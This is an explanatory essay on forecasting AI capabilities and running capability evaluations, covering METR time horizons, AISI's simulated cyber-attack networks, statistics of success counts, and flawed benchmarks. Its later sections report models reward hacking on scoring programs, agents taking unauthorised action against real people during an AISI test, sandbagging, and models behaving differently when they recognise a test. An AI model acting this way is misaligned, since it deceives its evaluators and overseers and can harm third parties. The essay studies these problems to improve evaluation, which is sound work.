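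If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the whole line moves up without getting steeper. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects long tasks differently from short ones. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have made such an error by giving harder tasks to stronger professionals, and the public data cannot rule this out. The hard tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and growth would look slower than it was.

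Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter. Barry changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Across the reasonable alternatives Barry tried, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

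A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model was good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, both of which count against leaked answers as the explanation. Barry suspects that the horizon drops because so few tasks carry so much weight. Models that cheat on the scoring can also distort results, which the section on controlled evaluations covers.

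A twofold error is too small to explain the rise in horizons from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. But the slow and fast trends differ by about as much over six months, so short stretches of the graph are weak evidence about whether progress is accelerating.

### Steps that are not equally hard

A tenfold increase always covers the same distance on METR's graph, which suggests that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as much of an achievement as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two achievements are equal.

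METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount with every doubling of the time humans need to complete them. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this with a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, but has the same shape for all 26 systems. They then checked how well each version predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their two versions did better than METR's on all 12 measures, although the intervals for most individual systems were too wide to show a difference.

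The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Within that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This finding mostly changes the estimates for GPT-4-era systems. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same horizons.

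Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system from all its successes and failures, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's graph therefore seems to be a good record of how systems compare on these tasks, but a less good conversion of their ability into hours of human work.

That distinction matters for extrapolation because, even if ability keeps growing at the same rate, converting it into hours requires knowing how human time relates to difficulty, and nobody knows that beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance for the straight line to continue. Horizons could leap with little improvement in ability if the curve flattens again, or stall while systems keep improving if it steepens. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no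 good y-axis*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. If so, "exponential improvement" would describe the measure and not capability itself.

Cotra raises a different problem with very long tasks, which is that a project lasting months can usually be split into smaller pieces, while an hour of debugging has to be kept in one person's head. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because separate people could do them in parallel. If most year-long software projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably will not fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Even so, the difference between a 200-hour horizon and a 2,000-hour one might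 matter much less than the difference between 2 hours and 20.

The time a task takes humans also has to predict whether AI will succeed at it. It predicts success well on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which it did not: METR's own attempt with video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields, a time horizon might not mean much, even if the test contains many tasks.

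### What people infer from the graph

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes the conclusions people draw from the graph. He writes that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. He also notes that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, called it the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

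In its answers to common objections, METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in any job. It gives three reasons. The people it times are new to each task, so they are more like freelancers on their first day than employees who know the code. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. When METR announced the original results in 2025, it said that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

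In these replies, METR concedes a good deal about the level of the horizon but still defends the trend. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons were sometimes much longer or shorter. If that holds generally, someone could measure the current horizon in a new field and use the doubling time from software.

The recent doubling times may apply to tasks with checkable answers and not to work in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had too little early data on it to be confident. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues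 from company data that extrapolated horizons far exceed those on real research tasks (see the later section on AI research).

### Sudden jumps in ability

Even with a good trend, a forecaster may worry that some abilities will appear without warning, a possibility researchers argued about in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance while larger ones did far better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

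Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, a model can improve steadily long before its score rises. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by how close they came to the correct one, the jumps became gradual improvements.

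This effect can be large. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of one another. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 95% per step, the probability is about 8%, and at 99% it is about 61%. Somebody who tracks only completed tasks would therefore see a useless system become a useful one as the error rate per step falls from 10% to 1%.

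The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done. An attacker who must get through 50 steps gains almost nothing from the 90% model and a great deal from the 99% one. The practical lesson of the dispute is to use measures that can show improvement before any model finishes the whole task. A test can do this by recording partial progress, such as the average number of steps that AISI reported for its simulated network. The time horizon can also show such improvement because it includes tasks of many lengths.

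Real tasks are more complicated than this because models can notice and fix their mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others. If Opus 4.5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of the time a task takes a human, its 80% horizon would have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes, but METR's fitted curve put it at 27 minutes. A forecaster therefore cannot predict a model's success on a long task just by multiplying together its success rates on single steps.

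### When an extrapolation is usable

An extrapolation needs a measure that stays the same, or at least a way to connect the old version to the new one. When METR replaces tasks, running the same models on both suites shows how much of a change in results comes from the tasks. A forecast should also name its task suite, because "a 50-hour time horizon by the end of next year" could be true on one suite and false on another.

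The method should also have a record of forecasts checked against later data, because a line that fits past points well may still predict badly. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised suite. Doubling every 196 days from there gives about 160 minutes for the best model nine months later, but Opus 4.5 reached 320. METR described growth over 2025 as consistent with the earlier trend, which is defensible given the wide intervals, but someone who planned around 160 minutes would have been off by a factor of two.

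A forecast needs an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the current measurement and the growth rate. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. Even if Opus 4.5's time horizon were exactly 320 minutes, growth at those rates would bring the time horizon to between 26 and 57 hours a year later. Uncertainty about the 320 minutes widens that range, and even the wider range doesn't account for a change in the trend itself.

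A forecaster has to compare rival curves. The most important rival to an exponential starts out the same and then levels off. METR does not fit such a curve, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data lead to very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to trust any particular ceiling, but they do not show that there is none. It helps to work out in advance when the rival curves will differ by more than the measurement error, and whether the test will still work at that point. The 19-hour and 90-hour forecasts for November 2026 were far enough apart, but both exceeded the suite's usable limit of 16 hours.

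Finally, the forecaster should say what would make the trend break. For example, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026 on the revised figures, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. If reinforcement learning reaches that share and horizons on an unchanged suite keep growing tenfold a year, the explanation is wrong, and so is the reason for expecting a slowdown.

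## Showing a capability in a controlled evaluation

A forecast about AI becomes a claim about an existing system once somebody runs that system on the task. The evaluator has to decide exactly what claim to test and how to score it, choose the tasks, measure human performance on them, and set the tools and budget. Then the evaluator tries to get the model's best performance, runs repeated trials, inspects the records, reports the uncertainty, and lets others repeat the work. A mistake at any of these steps can change the result, and some mistakes show up only when people read individual attempts.

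### The claim, the tasks and the human comparison

An evaluation's design depends on what it is meant to establish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* reports that large AI developers commonly use three designs. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation has the model, or people using it, carry out a large part of an attack from start to finish.

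"The Last Ones" is AISI's threat simulation of an attack on a company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 machines in four separate parts. The model starts without login credentials. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, use them to move from machine to machine, and reach a protected database.

An evaluator can count only complete attacks or give credit for partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives partial credit and groups the 32 steps of the attack into nine milestones. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. But AISI also found that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 therefore scores zero if only complete attacks count, but gets almost three quarters as far as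 Mythos Preview if steps count. Both rules are reasonable, but an evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the results can make the gap look large or small. Partial credit can also mislead because the steps are not equally hard, so 22 of 32 steps may be much more or much less than two thirds of the work.

The tasks have to require the ability named in the claim. AISI built a second network, "Cooling Tower", to test attacks on the systems that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

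Tasks can also be too easy to pass. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found faulty tasks in seven of them. On one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. Any evaluator can easily check for this problem by running a do-nothing agent before testing a real one. Some tests also use a language model to play the customer. In another study Caban cites, agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

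Human baselines help readers interpret a model's score. Open Philanthropy, a funder that called for better capability tests in early 2025, often wants results for both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, incentives, time and training. Professionals are the right comparison for a claim that AI can replace an expert, and novices for a claim that it can help an amateur. Almost any model will look good compared with people who are poorly paid and using unfamiliar tools. Human attempts can also reveal broken tasks, since a task that no skilled person can finish may have unclear instructions or a faulty scoring program. Good baselines are expensive, though. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its shorter security tasks, and its figure of 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is an estimate. That figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview worked as well as a human who had 20 hours.

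### Tools, budget and elicitation

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. For "The Last Ones", AISI used a simple scaffold in which the model alternated between reasoning and acting, along with a standard collection of hacking tools. When a long attempt approached the limit on how much text the model could handle at once, the software condensed the earlier part.

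Whether a model succeeds can depend on how many tokens it is allowed to use. AISI has six security tasks that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI has also found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve. An evaluation can use a limit as long as the resulting claim includes it. GPT-5.5 could not reliably do the sixth task with 2.5 million tokens, but it would have been false to say that it could not reliably do the task at all.

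Elicitation means using prompts, tools, training and computing budget to bring out a system's best performance. The evaluators risk helping the model with the test itself. METR guards against this by splitting its tasks into a small development set and a larger test set. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix irrelevant failures on the development set, and only then run the test set. If they kept adjusting the prompt until the model passed the test tasks, the score would partly reflect their own hints. Open Philanthropy listed how to measure this human effort as an open question. An outsider can at least ask how long the evaluators spent on elicitation, and whether they spent as long on the older model they used for comparison.

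Internet access makes a test more realistic but can let a model look up answers or act outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, on 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given its test agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters to see what they could do. Besides the harm, this is a measurement problem, because an agent that can leave the simulated network may succeed or fail for reasons unrelated to that network.

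### Repeated trials and what the counts support

A language model can respond differently each time it attempts the same task, so evaluators need to run each task several times and report how much the result could have differed by chance. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the model would succeed 3 or more times in 10 only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 3 or fewer successes would be equally rare.

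The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, so comparing the counts directly is better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their 9 successes in 20 attempts at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). These counts therefore do not establish that the model improved.

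The model probably did improve, judging by its success on "Cooling Tower" and Epoch AI's comparison across many benchmarks. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change in success rate from 30% to 60% on "The Last Ones" alone. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, these attempts could take more than 8 billion tokens in total.

With so few attempts, a single run can change a ranking. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. Either count supports the claim that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack, but the first puts it behind the original Mythos Preview and the second puts them level.

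Running a model a thousand times on "The Last Ones" would give a precise success rate for that network only. To generalise, an evaluator needs many tasks and has to treat attempts at the same task as related when calculating uncertainty. If a model attempts each of 20 tasks ten times and always gets the same result on the same task, the 200 attempts contain about as much information as 20. AISI accounts for this in its time horizons by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks, then a random sample of attempts within each task, and recalculating the estimate. The spread of 1,000 such recalculations gives the uncertainty interval.

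### What one success proves

One verified success proves that the act is possible under the conditions of the test, no matter how many times the same model fails. This is enough for some purposes. For example, a company that believed no AI system could take over a network like its own should change its mind after one system completes an attack on a close copy of that network.

One success in one attempt is very poor evidence about the success rate, since it is compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate above 2.5%. A single success also does not show what a success normally costs, because the evaluator may have got lucky early or discarded many failures. Nor does it show that the attack would work against active defenders, which "The Last Ones" did not include.

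Evaluators sometimes report how many tasks a model solved at least once. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short security challenges, or 91%, at least once. Its success rate per attempt could be much lower. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would also be expected to solve about 20 of the 22 at least once if it had ten independent tries at each.

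Irregular published average success rates for a harder set of challenges, which use real software and hardware:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

Decision-makers often want a single capability level instead of a row of percentages. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests fixing a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the model's performance falls to that rate. Both models in the table reach the Hard level at a 10% threshold. At 20%, GPT-6 Astra still reaches it, but GPT-5.6 Sol does not even reach Easy. The right threshold depends on how many attempts the user can make. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for AI.

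### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A passing score shows only that the scoring program accepted the result. The model might have found the answer in a file the evaluators forgot to remove, or changed the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the reward for a task without doing it as intended. It is common, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

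METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacking, and its staff also read some of the records. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the scores. METR also checks whether the model ran out of tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks from first access to final result, although in theory the thousand or so attempts could finish in a day.

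Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to count it. In results published in June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was treated. The obvious options are to count a cheating attempt as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and one would expect these to give the lowest, middle and highest figures respectively.

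The three ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated measure different things. Counting them as failures measures how often the model did the task properly, but it underrates a model that could have done the task and took a shortcut instead. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard. Counting them as successes measures how often the model got past the scoring program. This is the wrong measure for a claim about software engineering, though someone worried about models that defeat automatic checks might want it.

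The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the fastest pace METR had estimated in January, one doubling every 89 days. GPT-5.6 Sol would be slightly behind Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours and far ahead of it at 71 hours. METR did not consider the figures robust, and only the lowest is within the 16 hours that its tasks could measure reliably. In such a case, the best an evaluator can do is choose the rule before the test and also publish the results under the other rules.

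### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of whether AI could fix problems in real software. It has 500 problems from public projects. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and automatic tests then check whether the change works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

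OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, the share of faulty problems in the whole 500-problem benchmark is probably lower, but it would be at least 16% even if the other 362 had no faults. For years, people could have taken some of those failures as a limit on what AI can do.

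The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, and they can combine. If a test accepts only solutions that share an arbitrary detail with the original programmer's, a model that has memorized the original will pass, while one that solves the problem independently may fail. Gains above about 84% may therefore come partly from memorization.

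A replacement benchmark needs checking too, and OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Faulty tests and leaked answers are both fairly simple to check for. To find faulty tests, skilled programmers can read a sample of the rejected solutions and judge whether they work. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept the code is a separate question for tests in real working conditions.) To detect leaked answers, Open Philanthropy asks evaluators to keep a representative set of tasks private and compare scores on the private and public ones.

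When people or language models do the scoring, evaluators should also measure how much the scorers agree. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on testing AI agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate likely problems, so the proportion may be lower in the field as a whole. Agreement alone is not enough. The automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified gave consistent verdicts, but many were wrong.

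### A network with defences

After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", AISI built harder networks. The hardest so far, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it.

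The new network answers some of the objections to the old one. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the computers looks for attacks. AISI told the models to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research section, but gave them no instructions for doing so. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools.

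GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed and that an infrastructure problem ended its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The exact 95% interval for a success rate of 12 in 12 starts at about 74%, so this is good evidence of reliability on this network as well as of ability. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower end is about 72% if the interrupted attempt is left out and 62% if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out seems fair because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers can judge that only because AISI disclosed the fault.

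AISI also reported that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is the better figure for estimating what an attack would cost, although headlines cited the five-hour run.

However, a router was accidentally misconfigured, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials. The result therefore supports the claim that these models can take over a network like this one once they have some access to its interior, but not that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

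Several defences were also missing. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security fixes, and the network had no ordinary users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. Most importantly, no security team was watching or responding. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions of the models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so these caveats should not reassure a company with old software and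 nobody monitoring it.

Irregular's tests of the same models support the comparison. The average success rate on complete attack sequences rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular used different tasks, so its results are not a replication, but they make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra's advantage comes only from some peculiarity of Zero Energy.

### The record an outsider needs

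In a strict replication, another team runs the same model on the same tasks. This is difficult for dangerous capabilities, because publishing the tasks could help attackers and would let the answers leak into training data. An evaluator can instead give the tasks to a few trusted teams, or let them read the full records. Such outside checks matter most when a developer tests its own product. Open Philanthropy gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which leading models at first scored under 2%. OpenAI then reported 25% for its model o3, but it had run the test itself, used much more computing power and had access to the benchmark.

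Before accepting a positive result, an outsider should be able to see at least the following:

- The exact claim and the scoring rule, with the date on which the evaluator fixed them.
- The version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on.
- The scaffold, tools, internet access, and limits on tokens, time and money.
- Where the tasks came from, whether the model could have seen them, and how the evaluator obtained any human comparison.
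- What the evaluator did to improve performance, and on which tasks.
- The number of attempts started, completed, excluded and successful, with the reason for each exclusion and an interval for the success rate.
- How people checked the successful attempts for cheating, leaked answers and human help, and how the result changes if suspicious attempts are counted differently.
- Known errors in the setup, and the main differences between the test and the setting to which the claim refers.
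- Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who else has repeated it or read the records.

The complete record of one successful attempt may be enough to show that a model did something once, provided that an independent expert can confirm what the model was given and that it reached the goal. Claims about how often the model succeeds, or whether it is better than another model, need the full count of attempts, including the failures.

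## What a failed test shows

A model that completes an attack in a test network has shown that it can do so under those conditions. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have brought it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure does not set an upper bound.

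One example is CyberSecEval 2, a test on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory errors called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the errors with one attempt at each, and 100% with several attempts.

Weak elicitation is only one possible cause of failure. The scoring program may be faulty, the token limit may be too low, or the model may refuse the request or underperform on purpose. Running more attempts makes it less likely that the model failed by bad luck, but it does not fix any of these problems.

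### The bound after zero successes

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this bound, the model would have had a more than 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the bound is close to 3/n when n is large. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

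After no successes in 10 attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 26%. After none in 100, it could be as high as about 3%, and after none in 1,000, about 0.3%.

These bounds apply to a single attempt, but an attacker may make many. At a success rate of 26%, an attacker with ten attempts gets through at least once 95% of the time, so ten failures are no reassurance about an attacker who can try ten times. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has at most a 1% chance of getting through, an evaluator would need about 3,000 failures in a row. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the budget AISI allowed on "The Last Ones", those attempts could use 300 billion tokens.

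Testing each step of a task separately takes fewer resources, but the conclusion then depends on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a 2024 test in which two versions of Google's Gemini 1.0 failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They calculate how many attempts, counting every try at a single step, an agent could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

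The difference is so large because an agent that has to start over needs four successes in a row. If p is the success rate at each step and B the number of attempts, its chance of finishing is roughly Bp⁴ when p is small. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24. An attacker who has stolen a password can usually keep using it, so many real attacks are probably closer to the second case.

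### What makes the bound too confident

The attempts in a test are often not independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If 100 prompts come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 100 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 29 independent prompts. By this rough correction, a test with no successes in 100 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to nearly 10%, rather than 3%. Similarly, 100 approaches tried by one expert count as a single trial if each builds on the last.

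The bound also covers only tasks like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. Most of the queries came from ordinary use, however, so this does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts.

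Sometimes readers cannot tell what n is. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result is for repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counts challenges on which the model had 30 attempts each. In a Google report, the model had between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. "No successes in ten" could therefore mean 10 failed attempts or 300. A "0%" reported without n gives no upper bound on the success rate, and may be rounded.

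The most serious problem is that the test might not have detected the ability even if the model had it. Kaur's remedy is a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure produces the dangerous result with a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so with an acceptable one. After n independent failures, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by

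((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

Suppose a test draws a harmful answer from a dangerous model with probability q₁ and from an acceptable one with probability q₀. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single failure to draw a harmful answer divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If q₀ is 0.85, it divides them by only 1.5. If each prompt in a fixed set draws a harmful answer 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one, about 4,400 prompts would have to produce no harmful answers to divide the odds by nine.

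Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failed test is not strong evidence on its own that a model lacks an ability, but it can be when combined with a good positive control. Kaur finds that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability in them.

### Recovering a hidden ability

Researchers can make a positive control for sandbagging by training a model to hide something it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Their models performed well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the full ability without the password. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

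In a 2025 exercise at AISI, one team trained models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration recovered the hidden performance, but it also improved some models that were not hiding anything. An improvement after training therefore does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

These results are encouraging for tasks that people already know how to do. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can write demonstrations for an ability that humans lack, such as finding a kind of software flaw that no one has thought of. A model that learned on its own to hide an ability might also be harder to unlock than one that researchers trained to hide it.

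Evaluators can also look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's reasoning. In 2025 METR had an AI system review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote during its tests, and judged it unlikely that the model had underperformed deliberately. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Reviewing the reasoning works only if the model writes down its reasons for failing, and the checklist depends on the developer's answers being correct.

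### Models that recognise a test

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. Training against scheming reduced the models' covert misbehaviour but also increased their situational awareness, which includes recognising tests. Covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation, and fell when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they recognised the test.

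Measurements of test awareness from 2026 depend heavily on the method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after each interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without being asked in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 in only 2.3%. Anyone counting only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

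Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found such signs on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. By comparison, explicit references to being in a test appeared in about 9% of Opus 4.7's transcripts from one alignment evaluation.

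But internal signals are hard to interpret. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, could distinguish test prompts from real conversations using the internal activity of all six models they studied. But that activity barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test (the correlation was always below 0.19). They also report that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

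Donnelly and colleagues built a positive control for methods of detecting silent recognition. They trained an open-weight model on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. Given a prompt stating that it belonged to this family, the model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and to 14.8% of its answers to real user messages. None of the three types of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The sign is an artificial and imperfect label for recognition, but predicting it should have been fairly easy because the model relied on obvious cues.

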